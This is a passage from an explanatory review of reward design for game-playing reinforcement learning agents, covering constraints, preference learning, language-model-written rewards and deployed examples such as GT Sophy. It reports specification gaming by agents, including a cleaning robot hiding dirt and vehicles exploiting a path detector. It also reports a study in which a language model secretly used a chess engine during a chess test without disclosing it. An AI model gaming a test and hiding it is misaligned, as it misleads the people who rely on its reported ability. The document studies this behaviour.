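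The last column gives the scores of agents that trained with the mask and then played without it. On the three larger maps, these agents scored far higher than the agents trained with penalties, but on the smallest map they scored lower than the best of the penalty-trained agents. On every map they tried many invalid actions, because they had never needed to learn which ones to avoid. The studio therefore has to keep the mask in the released game.

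Masking only works if a program can tell, before the agent acts, that an action would break the rule. That is easy for an order to a unit that doesn't exist or a purchase the player can't afford. It is also possible for stepping into lava if the character moves one square at a time. If the character has momentum, it may be unable to stop before the lava, so the program would have to block an earlier action. An empty energy tank also results from many earlier decisions. A requirement to look at the marker 90% of the time does not forbid any single action.

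A mask also allows no exceptions. If the only route to the goal crosses a strip of lava, an agent with a 1% allowance can learn to cross it, but a masked agent can never reach the goal.

### Detectors, thresholds and averages

With all of these methods, the designer still has to write a program that recognises each violation, and the agent can exploit whatever that program misses. Brodeur's *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars* describes an internship at Ubisoft spent applying Roy and colleagues' method to vehicles in a game, where one earlier reward function had run to almost 400 lines. The vehicles had to follow a path at a target speed. A few hours into training, they began to turn round at the start and drive away at the right speed until the episode ended. The detector for leaving the path measured only how far a vehicle was to the left or right of it, so it did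 not register vehicles driving off behind the starting point. Brodeur added a constraint that required progress along the path, and after about 20 hours of training the vehicles drove properly.

The same failure could have happened with a weighted reward. Separate constraints made it easier to fix, because the new rule needed only a detector and a threshold, and the program rebalanced the weights automatically.

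Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested how much a cost can achieve when the designer knows exactly how the agent might cheat. A robot on a five-by-five grid has 40 steps to deal with four pieces of dirt. It can vacuum up a piece and carry it to a bin, or hide it under a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty, so hiding dirt works as well as removing it. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece hidden and another 1 for still holding dirt when time ran out:

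| Training reward | Final sensor reading (maximum 24) | Pieces hidden | Pieces delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 23 | 2 | 0 |
| Sensor minus twice the cost | 23 | 0 | 2 |

In this game, any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be in the bin, under a rug or carried by the robot. The cost therefore equals the gap between what the sensor rewards and what the robot has actually cleaned. Few games allow this gap to be measured so exactly. Even here, the robot finished with one undelivered piece. The penalty for that comes only at the end, so with a discount factor of 0.95, it counts for less than the reward for picking up the dirt at least 14 steps earlier.

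The experiment is weak evidence for constrained learning in general. Osei fixed the weight at 2 instead of letting the program adjust it, used a single layout, and drew half of the second agent's training data from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which may explain much of that agent's success. Osei also proves that a hard cap on cheating would guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning in every episode, relative to the sensor's reward. Osei suggests enforcing the cap by masking or by ending the episode early, but this version remains untested.

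Thresholds are easier to choose than weights because a designer can understand "1% of steps" before training starts, but they can still be impossible to meet. Brodeur could not require a vehicle to drive at exactly its target speed, since its speed is practically always a little above or below. Brodeur instead used two constraints, one limiting the share of time above the target and the other limiting the share below. The two thresholds must add up to at least 100%, because the vehicle is always either above or below the target. If both were 55%, for example, a vehicle that hovered around the target would comply, but so would one that crawled for half the journey and raced through the rest.

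Limits on the share of time suit lava and energy better than rare, serious acts. Suppose a soldier fires on someone who is surrendering once in every 10,000 steps, and the designer sets the threshold at zero. With the simple update rule and a step size of β = 0.03, the multiplier rises by 0.000003 per update on average, so adding 1 to the penalty would take more than 300,000 updates. A larger step size for this constraint would help, but the designer would again be tuning constraints one by one.

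Roy acknowledges that some behaviours do not fit a yes-or-no detector and that training takes longer when the weights have to adapt. In Roy's experience, designers save more time than this by rewriting the reward less often, so Roy's thesis takes constraints as the recommended default. That advice is sound for rules that a program can check. Sony's researchers could have set any percentage limit on unfair collisions, but they had no program that could tell which collisions were unfair.

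## Having people or language models supply the reward

Sony's researchers could not write a program that recognised unfair collisions, though stewards and test drivers could recognise them by watching. In such cases, designers can ask people to judge examples of play, train a network to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. Alternatively, they can describe the behaviour they want in words and have a language model write the reward function.

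### Learning a reward from people's choices

People can show what they want by playing the character themselves. A program can search for a reward function under which their play would score well, or train a network to reward play that resembles theirs. Both methods require someone who can play in the desired style. Large collections of recorded matches are easier to get, but they include beginners and players who misbehave.

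Choosing between two clips is less demanding. The usual method trains a network to give each clip a score, R, and assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice the person made. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising choice changes the network more.

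Only differences between scores affect the prediction. If the clips are equally long, adding 1 to the reward for every step changes no prediction, but it gives an agent a reason to drag out the episode. The designer still has to choose this constant because the comparisons can't determine it.

Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* describes a prototype that lets game designers set an agent's style this way. In the test task, an agent must get around two walls to reach a goal. If it is rewarded only for getting there quickly, it scrapes along the walls, which would look odd in a game character. Adding a penalty for being near a wall can make the agent avoid walls too much if the penalty's weight is too high.

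With the prototype, the designer watches two segments of play side by side and picks the one closer to the desired style. A network learns to predict style from these choices, and its output is added to the task reward. The agent, which can already do the task, trains on the sum and produces new segments to compare. Fifty comparisons were enough to get the desired path. But the researchers acted as the designer, and they measured success by the average distance from the nearest wall, which a programmer could have written into a reward. They expected more complex styles to need more comparisons and had not yet tested the tool with designers.

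Learning the style reward did not remove the problem of weighting it against the task reward. At first, the style reward had so much influence that the agent failed the task. In one case, it went to the point farthest from the walls and ignored the goal. Potential-based shaping, with the style score as the potential, helped.

It is puzzling that this changed the agent's path, because true potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy here is to scrape along the walls. One possible reason is that the method, as Microsoft Research describes it, subtracts the previous style score without discounting. As with GT Sophy's passing term, this would leave a small reward at every step for being in a good position. Training may also have ended before the agent reached the best policy.

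The researchers then had the designer set a minimum task reward, which is easier to understand, instead of the style weight. If the agent loses 1 point per second, a minimum of −15 means that it must arrive within 15 seconds. The program raises the style weight while the agent has time to spare and lowers it as performance approaches the limit. In tests, agents kept farther from the walls as the minimum was lowered from 150 to 110. They started with a reward of 150, so when the minimum was also 150 they had no reward to spare and hardly changed their path.

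*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested preference learning in Bleeding Edge, a commercial four-against-four team game. Players start on a small island and leave it by one of three jump pads. The researchers wanted an agent that used only the images on the screen and always took a particular pad.

They first trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. It reached one of the pads in 56% of attempts, and in 89% after further training on 300 selected examples, but its attempts were still spread across all three pads. They then trained a reward network on comparisons between the agent's attempts. Because this network reused what the agent had learned from human play, about 100 comparisons were enough for it to predict more than 90% of new ones correctly. They estimated that a person could make that many comparisons in under an hour.

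Reinforcement learning with this reward taught the agent to take the left pad reliably, but when the target was the right pad, it succeeded only about 40% of the time after a day of training. Only 1% of its earlier successful trips to the right pad had begun at the starting points on the right-hand side. When it started there, it almost never did what the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers solved this by having the agent imitate the best-scoring fifth of the recorded attempts before reinforcement learning began.

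A rule, not a person, made the comparisons in this experiment. It ranked the target pad above the other pads and any pad above none, with quicker attempts first. The results therefore show that the method can turn consistent preferences into behaviour, but not how well it works for a vague idea such as sportsmanship, on which people partly disagree.

### Language models that write reward functions

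Eureka, a system from 2023, made language models a popular tool for reward design. It gives a language model a description of the task and the environment's source code, and the model writes several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one and measures how well the agent does the task. It then gives the model the results, including how each part of the reward changed during training, and the model writes an improved batch.

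The search needs a numerical measure of success to decide which reward function is best. This measure is easy to write if a robot has to reach a target, but Ma and colleagues point out that for other tasks it can be as hard to write as the reward.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, applied a similar idea to Minecraft, a game of exploration and building in which rewards are very sparse. They used GPT-4 in three roles: one writes the reward function, another reviews the code, and the third examines failed attempts and suggests changes. In one task, the agent had to find diamonds underground without dying in lava. The reward function went through these revisions:

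| What the agent did | Change to the reward |
|---|---|
| Moved back and forth to collect the reward for moving | Encourage it to visit new places |
| Died in lava | Penalise it when lava stays in view |
| Looked up or down so that lava was out of view | Restrict how far up or down it looks |

After the last change, the agent turned left or right to avoid the lava and kept searching. The language model had made the same sort of mistakes as human designers, including penalising the agent for seeing lava instead of for being in danger from it. But it could correct them using records of play.

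Reinforcement learning improved the agent only when the reward function was corrected. The agent had learned the basics by imitation and found diamonds in 38.9% of attempts before any reinforcement learning. Training on a reward function from the writer alone lowered this to 35.1%. Adding the reviewer raised it to 40.5%, adding the analysis of failures instead raised it to 43.1%, and using both raised it to 45.2%. The reviewer caught errors such as code that looked for "magma" when the game's name for it was "lava".

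Li and colleagues did not let the language model set the size of the rewards. The model wrote one function for final success or serious failure and another for progress, and the program used only whether each result was positive, negative or zero. A nonzero result counted as 1 or −1 from the first function and as 0.1 or −0.1 from the second. This prevents absurdly large rewards, but the progress function can still have to weigh one goal against another. If a step brings the agent closer to a diamond and also brings lava into view, the function has to rate the step as good or bad overall.

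The analysis also covered only the last 32 steps of each failed attempt. Those steps can show an agent walking into lava, but not that it has been circling the same area for ten minutes.

### From one sentence to a racing agent

Gran Turismo is a harder test because there is no agreed numerical measure of sportsmanship. Ma and colleagues gave a language model the goal "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and tried to match GT Sophy, an agent trained with a reward that experts had refined by hand. The researchers tidied up the names and comments in a list of the available measurements, and gave the model that list instead of the game's code.

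Each round of the search has five stages:

1. GPT-4o writes ten reward functions, each a weighted sum of simple terms, and chooses the weights. The program tests that the code runs.
2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements of recorded driving.
3. The program trains an agent on each of the five for a fifth of the usual training length.
4. GPT-4.1, a model that can process images, compares every pair of agents using video and data from the game. The program turns the ten results into a ranking with the same formula that preference learning uses.
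5. A person watches the best agent and writes a comment. The language model receives the comment, the best reward function and its training record for the next round.

After four rounds, the researchers trained agents on the final reward function for the full training length. They ran the search ten times, and ran two simpler versions ten times each. One version kept the human comments but wrote only one reward function per round, following an earlier method called Text2Reward. The other kept the full search but had a language model write the comments.

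| Version | Valid final agents | Better than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One candidate per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Full search, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy was 318 metres behind the leader on average, and an experienced human player was 549 metres behind. All of them started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The language model could therefore produce a reward function that beat one experts had refined over years, although most of its attempts did not.

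Human comments made the clearest difference. Without them, seven of the ten final agents spent too long off the track or in contact with other cars. With them, even the version that tried one reward function at a time usually stayed within the limits. Only three comments per search could affect the final reward, since the fourth came after the last round. Writing them took very little work compared with tuning a reward by hand, but they came from one of the researchers, who knew what to look for. Trying several reward functions at a time may have helped too, but the difference between three successes and one in ten searches is too small to be sure.

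"Valid" here means only that an agent passed the earlier test of contact time and time off the track. The test doesn't account for who was to blame, so stewards might have rejected some valid agents and accepted some invalid ones. It also favours GT Sophy, because the limits were based on GT Sophy's own agents, which therefore pass by definition.

The image model was a reasonable judge of the agents. It agreed with people 74% of the time, while people agreed with each other 79% of the time. But it relied heavily on the game data. It agreed with people 71% of the time when given only that data and 63% when given only the video, which was all that people had used to judge. A style that people can see but no measurement captures would have been much harder for this model to judge. Both models predate the current generation, so newer ones may do better.

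The filter in the second stage probably contributed little. For each reward function, it counts the earlier comparisons in which that function gives the preferred agent a higher average reward. A function that agrees with P of D comparisons scores (2P − D)/D, which ranges from −1 if it agrees with none to 1 if it agrees with all. The researchers found that this score predicted which agents would do better only after about 100 comparisons. Each round added ten, so the filter had no comparisons to use in the first round and only 30 in the last.

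The researchers also used this method to train one agent to race in reverse and another to drift as much as possible, and each needed only one search. Nobody had trained agents to do either in Gran Turismo 7 before, so there was no expert reward for comparison, and people judged the results by watching.

### Good terms with the wrong weights

The language model rarely failed to identify what to reward. All 200 of its reward functions that Ma and colleagues examined included terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track. Of these, 91% also encouraged smooth driving and 59% rewarded clean overtaking. After the researchers adjusted the weights, nearly all the functions gave almost the same rewards on recorded driving as the best one, so the successful and unsuccessful functions seemed to differ mainly in their weights.

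To test this, the researchers took two searches that had produced poor results. They adjusted the weights of each search's final reward function until its rewards almost perfectly matched the best function's rewards on recorded driving, then trained new agents. One set of agents improved. The other finished in better positions than before but had more collisions, and performed worse than agents trained on the best function.

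A near-perfect match can hide an important difference because serious events are rare. If the reward for progress varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 1, and collisions occur at random on 1% of steps, then a reward function that subtracts 2 for a collision and one that subtracts 1 have a correlation of about 0.995. Yet an agent trained with the smaller penalty has half as much reason to avoid a collision. It may collide more often, and then its driving no longer resembles the recordings. This example shows why agreement on old recordings is a weak test of a reward function, although the researchers did not establish that this effect caused their result.

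In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) had a language model adjust only the weights of a reward function. This study at Electronic Arts used a simple driving game and a reward with four terms: speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following the track. OpenAI's o3 model proposed weights, received a summary of how the trained agents performed, and tried again. A human expert did the same task with the same information, and neither could watch the agents drive.

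| Attempt | Laps completed with the language model's weights | Laps completed with the expert's weights | Expert's penalty for leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | 20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | 50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | 100 |

The language model did well almost immediately and then improved slowly. The expert started worse but reached a higher peak, then again doubled the penalty for leaving the road, and the results got worse. In that last attempt, 52% of episodes ran out of time, which suggests some agents had become too cautious to finish a lap. The results varied greatly between the five agents trained with those reward weights, so the same penalty might have worked better in another set of runs.

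A studio would keep the best agent instead of the last one, and the expert's best agent beat the language model's by 93.6% to 80.4%. But the language model can retune the weights whenever somebody changes the cars or the track, without taking up an expert's time. It still had some expert help, because the researchers had already written the four terms and the instructions explained what each one did and when to raise or lower its weight.

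### Two cooks and one bonus

When several agents share a task, the designer also has to decide who receives each reward. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) studied this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. In one kitchen, a counter separates the cooks, so one has to pass ingredients across it for the other to put in the pot. Only soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20.

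The game's simulator comes with extra rewards to help agents learn, including 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. But a cook gets the 5 even if the soup is worthless, and each bonus goes only to the cook who performs the action, so the one who passes the onions gets nothing for them. Agents trained on these rewards delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes, all of them invalid and most containing a single onion.

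Urgun and Gungor gave a language model a way to detect the first fault before training an agent. Their program takes a recorded moment of play and runs the next step twice, once with one cook acting while the other stays still, and once with both staying still. Subtracting the second reward from the first shows what the function encourages at that moment. The difference was +5 for picking up a worthless soup.

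The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, used these measurements to revise the rewards. A difference below zero means that the reward discourages the mistake:

| Reward function | Difference for starting an invalid soup | Difference for picking up an invalid soup | Score in one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | +5 | 2.0 |
| Penalise both mistakes | −1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Also share credit for placing useful ingredients | −0.5 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
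| Also credit the supplier when the other cook collects a valid soup | −0.5 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Penalising the mistakes stopped them, but the cooks then made no useful soup. Sharing the credit gave the supplier a reason to cooperate. OpenAI Five's team spirit setting had served a similar purpose by dividing rewards among the heroes.

To check how much sharing the reward mattered, the researchers kept the two cooks' total reward the same but gave all the credit for placing an ingredient to the cook at the pot. The average score fell by about 68 points, to 0.4, because the other cook stopped supplying ingredients. This effect depends on each cook learning from its own reward, and it would disappear with an algorithm that gives both cooks the team's total.

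In five new training runs, the final reward function averaged 87.2. A language model with the same tools but without the measurements produced a function that averaged 37.3, and a search modelled on Eureka reached 65.1. But a small manual change, splitting the original bonuses equally between the cooks, gave 65.6. With twice as much training, the scores were closer, at 168.0 for the final reward function and 163.1 for the Eureka-style one, so much of the benefit was faster learning. The researchers ran each search only once, and another search might have ranked the methods differently.

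The measurements worked because people had already decided which soups were valid and which events to check. They also designed separate checks for the study's other game, in which two agents have to collect food together. A language model could probably write such checks for a clear recipe, but before it could write one for unfair collisions, someone would have to say which recorded collisions were unfair.

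### What people still have to judge

Much recent work on language models makes the search for reward functions more efficient without changing how it measures success. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, examined an earlier search method on seven robot tasks and found that 77% of its 684 reward functions neither improved on the best so far nor informed a later attempt. They let a language model consult the full record of past attempts and decide what to try next. Across ten tasks with two robot hands, this raised the average success rate by 29.9% relative to the average of the methods they compared. They still gave the model the score that defined success as part of the task, so a better search could only find better ways to raise that score.

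An agent can achieve the stated goal and still ignore part of the instruction. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) report in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that robots trained on rewards written by language models often do this. In their system, a model also looks at the robot's movements and revises the reward when the movements don't match the instructions. On 16 tasks, robots trained this way followed instructions much better than those trained with other methods and succeeded about as often.

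*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses video in a similar way to judge how robots move. A four-legged robot told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag the back ones, because that still earns the reward for moving forward. A video model can detect and describe this fault, and language models then plan a change to the reward. The average rating for matching the requested movement rose from 3.56 to 4.14 out of 5. But a video model also gave these ratings, so the method may have learned partly to produce movements that such models rate highly. People preferred its results in 51% to 63% of comparisons with other methods, which is a smaller improvement than the ratings suggest.

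Instructions for a long task may also specify the order of its parts. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), by Qian, Diaz and colleagues, uses a language model to write two reward functions. One rewards the choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous subtask. The other rewards how the agent carries out the current one. For the guard who must search opposite sides at two doors, the first choice could then affect the reward for the second. Qian, Diaz and colleagues prove that this structure can express more than a single reward based only on the current state and action. Their agents also followed instructions better in experiments, but the designer still has to supply the subtasks and specify the right order.

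The wording of a person's instructions can matter as much as the reward. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's model Astra that a chess test measured "your ability". A chess engine was available on the same computer, and Astra used it in all 20 games without ever disclosing this. When Hoang added a written definition of "your own ability" as relying on one's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten. Hoang concludes that the original wording was ambiguous and that the model may not have knowingly broken a rule.

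These were small tests of one model, and Hoang found the short wording by trying 41 versions of the prompt. A reader, Brendan Long, replied that this is the danger, because people need to know before giving an instruction that the model will do what they mean. A game studio can try several wordings and watch what happens, but for a rule such as "race fairly", it still needs someone who can tell from the result whether the model applied it as intended.

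## What the difficulty means for using reinforcement learning in games

Few released games contain characters trained by reinforcement learning. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), most studios still write their characters' behaviour by hand. They commonly use finite state machines, which switch a character between states such as patrolling and attacking, or behaviour trees, which select an action through a branching set of conditions. The difficulty of designing rewards may be one reason studios keep to these tools, but learned characters also need computing time during play, give designers less control, and have to improve on scripts that already work.

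In 2020, Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann interviewed 17 people who create characters for games at large studios, independent studios and industrial research labs. The interviewees described difficulties at every stage, from designing a character to building and evaluating it. The study covered hand-written characters as well as learned ones, so it cannot isolate the effect of reward design. *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) cites it for a point relevant to rewards, that the industry needs characters that behave like people rather than ones built to beat the game.

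In a 2026 overview of reinforcement learning work at Electronic Arts (EA), Sestini and colleagues list seven requirements for a learned character. It must train quickly, give designers control, fit in with the game's other systems, be easy to maintain, be easy to test and fix, behave believably, and need little computing time during play. Control and believable behaviour depend most directly on the reward. Training speed and ease of fixing determine how long it takes to correct a mistake in the reward.

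### The cost of ten revisions

Ma and colleagues report that a production-level GT Sophy agent takes about ten days to train on one A100 (a processor for training neural networks) and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. If a designer revises the reward ten times and fully trains an agent on each version before writing the next, the training takes 100 days and uses 2,400 A100 hours and 1,200 console-days. If the studio could rent an A100 for $2 an hour, those hours would cost $4,800. That is little for a large studio, so the wait of more than three months is probably the bigger problem.

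With ten times the hardware, a studio could train all ten versions in ten days, but the designer would have to write them all before seeing any results. Another option is to cut each trial to a fifth of the usual length, about two days, as Ma and colleagues did. Ten such trials and one full run would take 30 days. The shortened runs were usually good enough for comparing agents, but those agents had probably not finished learning, so a reward that works well only after long training could be rejected.

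The wait is much shorter for some other game tasks:

| Agent | One training run | Ten runs in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| GT Sophy, full training | 10 days | 100 days |
| GT Sophy, shortened trial | 2 days | 20 days |
| EA's football goalkeeper, standard algorithm | 2 to 4 days | 20 to 40 days |
| EA's football goalkeeper, improved algorithm | 12 hours | 5 days |
| Soldier's movement in Battlefield 6 | 2 hours | 20 hours |

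EA wanted developers to be able to train the goalkeeper overnight. The researchers achieved this by having the agent learn more from each recorded step, periodically resetting the networks, reusing recordings of the old scripted goalkeeper, and training on short situations instead of whole matches. These changes let developers discover a bad reward sooner, though they didn't make the reward easier to write.

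### When the game changes

A game in development can change every day. Gillberg, Bergdahl and colleagues (2023) warn in *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* that a trained agent will almost certainly need retraining as a result, which can also mean adjusting its rewards, inputs and algorithm settings. Changes to the game can also make recordings of human play useless.

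Even a small change to a game can make a reward function stop producing the behavior the designer wants. Suppose a goalkeeper earns 1 for a save and loses 0.08 in movement penalties for running out to meet a striker. Running out raises the chance of a save from 50% to 60%, a gain of 0.10, so it is worthwhile. A patch then makes strikers better at lifting the ball over the goalkeeper, and running out raises the chance only to 57%. The gain is now 0.07, less than the penalty, so a retrained goalkeeper stays on its line. If the designer still wants it to come out, the penalty has to drop below 0.07.

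An agent may also lack the information it needs on a new map. The soldier in EA's Battlefield 6 experiment receives a flat map of nearby obstacles, which does not represent destructible walls or multi-storey buildings. A better reward would not fix this, so the designer would have to change the agent's inputs and retrain it.

Hand-written behaviour also breaks when a game changes, and retraining an agent is sometimes easier than rewriting a script. While EA was developing Battlefield 2042, the settings that governed how its helicopters flew kept changing, and even expert players found the helicopters very hard to steer. Programmers had no time to keep rewriting the scripts that flew them in tests, so Gillberg and colleagues trained an agent to fly them instead. This worked because the agent's task, flying to a series of points, stayed the same while the controls changed.

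### From test pilots to opponents

Automated testing places the fewest demands on the reward. Battlefield V had 601 features to test, and Gillberg and colleagues estimate that testing them by hand would have taken about half a million hours. The helicopter agent had to check whether a pilot could reach every intended place on the map. Its reward had five terms. Four encouraged staying near the line between two points, facing the next point, getting closer to it and arriving, and the fifth penalised flying on its side or upside down. Nearly the same reward, without the fifth term, worked for drifting through the zero-gravity sections of the horror game Dead Space.

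An agent that flies an aircraft to test a game may fly in a way no human would, as long as it reaches its destination. If it exploits a fault in the game, the testers learn something useful, whereas the same behaviour in an opponent would annoy players. But exploiting a loophole that exists only in the reward still wastes a training run, and Gillberg and colleagues say that most game developers lack the expertise to write good rewards even for testing. They recommend continuing to use scripts for tests that need close control.

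Navigation needs more constraints once players can see the character. Ubisoft describes an agent that learned to cross a complex map but jumped unnecessarily and kept swinging its view from side to side. These movements would hardly matter in a test of whether every place is reachable, but they would look wrong in a companion walking beside the player. In another Ubisoft experiment, an agent in the fighting game For Honor learned to beat the game's scripted opponent by running away and ambushing it when it pursued, which was not the kind of fight the designer wanted.

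Such constraints can take up much of the work, as they did with EA's goalkeeper. Sestini and colleagues found it fairly easy to train a goalkeeper that beat the existing scripted one, but it moved so restlessly that players would not have found it believable or fun to face. The agent never tired, so it could move constantly to stop more shots, whereas human goalkeepers save their energy. The reward function therefore had to penalize restless movement and reward good positioning as well as saves. The team worked out these terms with a professional goalkeeper, who explained what a person would do in a series of training situations.

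An experienced player then faced the learned and scripted goalkeepers in random order, without knowing which was which. The learned one saved 54% of shots and the scripted one 48%. The player called the learned goalkeeper's movement much more realistic, though this was only one person's opinion. The researchers found in their own evaluation that it still moved more restlessly than the scripted one. EA (2026) has since released learned goalkeeper positioning in EA SPORTS FC 26. The learned part decides only where the goalkeeper should stand and how fast to get there.

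### GT Sophy in a released game

Although GT Sophy had to race fairly as well as fast, it reached the public within about a year of its first scientific publication. Sony AI and Polyphony Digital released it in Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023, for a limited time and on four circuits. In November 2023 it became a permanent feature, with more than 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1, in March 2025, let players set up their own races against it, with 19 tracks and more than 500 cars to choose from. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on.

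Much of the work in expanding GT Sophy had little to do with the reward. Training a separate agent for each of the 3,060 combinations of 340 cars and nine tracks, at ten days apiece, would take about 84 years on one set of hardware. The researchers instead trained GT Sophy to drive hundreds of cars. They had to find out which facts about a car it needed, and learned that drivetrain type mattered a great deal but weight was a poor guide to handling. They also redesigned the network to process these fixed facts separately from the changing state of the race, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 consoles.

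The intended objective also changed. The original agent had to beat champions, but the released one has to give beginners and experts an enjoyable race, so Sony AI worked with Polyphony Digital to balance its speed, sportsmanship and temperament. Sony AI also describes a 2024 method, Residual-MPPI, that adjusts the trained agent's driving, for example to make it more cautious, using data from as few as 100 laps, while the method it was compared with needed 80,000.

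GT Sophy shows that a studio can sell a game with a learned opponent that must respect soft rules. But Sony had its own research lab, close access to the game's developers, and far more consoles than most studios could spare, and it spent years refining the reward.

### Learned legs, written decisions

ARC Raiders, a shooter from Embark Studios, has sold more than 14 million copies, according to 80 Level's *How Embark Studios Used Unreal Engine to Create ARC Raiders*. Its large walking robots learned to move through reinforcement learning. In 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*, Embark's head of machine learning research, Martin Singh-Blom, explains that the learned part only controls how the robots walk. If a box is in the way, a behaviour tree gives the command to go forward, and the learned policy determines whether the robot climbs over the box or walks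 round it. The game's flying drones use conventional control methods because those work well enough.

The division of labour keeps the reward manageable, since it does not have to cover tactics or fairness to the player. Even so, Embark almost cut the system several times because the movement did not look good enough. Adversarial motion priors, a method that rewards the agent for moving like a set of examples, eventually raised the quality. This is strong evidence that style was a serious obstacle, and that a studio can sometimes overcome it by providing examples instead of writing a rule.

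The project also took five to ten people several years, and they had problems besides the reward. The robots could not use cameras, because rendering images on the game's servers would have cost too much. An early version of the robots' vision measured the height of the ground from above, which worked outdoors but failed inside buildings. *Learning to Move*, a conference talk by Singh-Blom (2026), also lists the difficulty of making the robots both responsive and stable. But the developers could cheat in ways that builders of real robots can't, such as by applying an invisible force to hold up a robot that starts to fall.

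### Computing time, control and good scripts

Computing time during play is limited, but studios have found ways to work within the limit. EA's goalkeeper has 200 microseconds to read the state of the game, run its network and return an action, which is about 1.2% of the time available for each frame at 60 frames per second. A network with roughly 300,000 parameters took 170 microseconds on the slowest hardware EA tested. For the Battlefield 6 soldier, gathering information about the surroundings was the slower part, and reusing data already in the game engine cut that from 27 microseconds to 14. These limits rule out large networks and detailed vision, but EA was still able to train both characters.

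Lack of control is harder to separate from reward design. A designer can change one branch of a behaviour tree, but changing one term in a reward can alter what the agent does everywhere. Better rewards would therefore remove part of the problem, but not all of it, because a network can also behave badly in situations that were rare in training.

EA handles such faults by building a practice situation around each one and retraining the goalkeeper, with half the data coming from the new situation and half from earlier training. The procedure does not involve rewriting the reward. Sestini and colleagues fixed three difficult situations in turn and measured the success rate after each fix:

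| Situation | Before | After fixing 1 | After fixing 2 | After fixing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| General training situations | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |

Each fix helped the situation it targeted, and in the third situation the agent came close to the best result the researchers thought possible. But fixing the first situation eliminated the agent's modest success in the second, and later fixes undid some of the earlier gains. EA therefore runs every new version through 344 tests, each with its own pass condition, such as moving towards the threatened post. Sestini and Jones (2026) present this testing in *Reinforcement Learning in 'FC26'* as a central part of getting the goalkeeper into the released game. The tests give designers some of the control that a script would have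 given them, but someone has to write them and retrain the agent whenever one fails.

Good scripts also leave less for a learned character to improve. In one experiment, the Battlefield 6 soldier with learned movement won 11 of 20 duels against the fully scripted version, about what we would expect if they were equally good. It did move more believably, but a studio would have to decide whether players would notice enough to justify the work. EA's scripted goalkeeper passed 94.0% of its tests and the learned one passed 91.5%, although developers had originally written the tests for the scripted goalkeeper.

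Players may also mistake scripted behaviour for learned behaviour. Some ARC Raiders players believed that the robots were learning to hunt them, but PC Gamer's *Congrats, you played yourself, Arc Raiders' machines aren't actually learning* reports that developers had scripted the hunting. A studio has little reason to take the trouble to design a reward for behaviour like this.

### Games where winning is the whole task

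If soft rules and style make rewards hard to design, reinforcement learning should do well in games where only winning matters and the engine enforces the rules, and there is good evidence that it does. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes an expert-level agent for the single-player card game Slay the Spire 2. Networks trained for five of the game's characters played the released version on a public livestream, with no human making decisions. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent for the online strategy game Generals.io that ranked among the top 25 human players, although it won only about 10% of its games against the top five.

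These agents still needed more than a correct definition of winning. Without shaping, the Generals.io agent soon settled on gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. Extra reward for building a material advantage made it more careful and much harder to beat. In *AlphaDefect*, the researchers removed the inputs that identified individual things in the game and continued training. The agent then won none of its test games, while an agent that kept those inputs won 57.3%. They ran each version only once, but the gap is large enough to show that an agent with a clear goal can still fail for lack of information.

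The card-playing agent also had looser computing limits. It could spend up to 30 seconds on some searches for a move, 150,000 times as long as EA's goalkeeper has for a decision, though it rarely needed that long. Such long searches are possible in a turn-based game, but an opponent in a football match has to react at once.

Most commercial strategy games still rely on scripted opponents, even though the genre has clear winning conditions and AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019. Cost and the need for predictable behaviour are part of the reason. Another is that studios want opponents that make interesting mistakes, suit the player's level and are satisfying to beat, and these qualities are harder to define exactly than winning.
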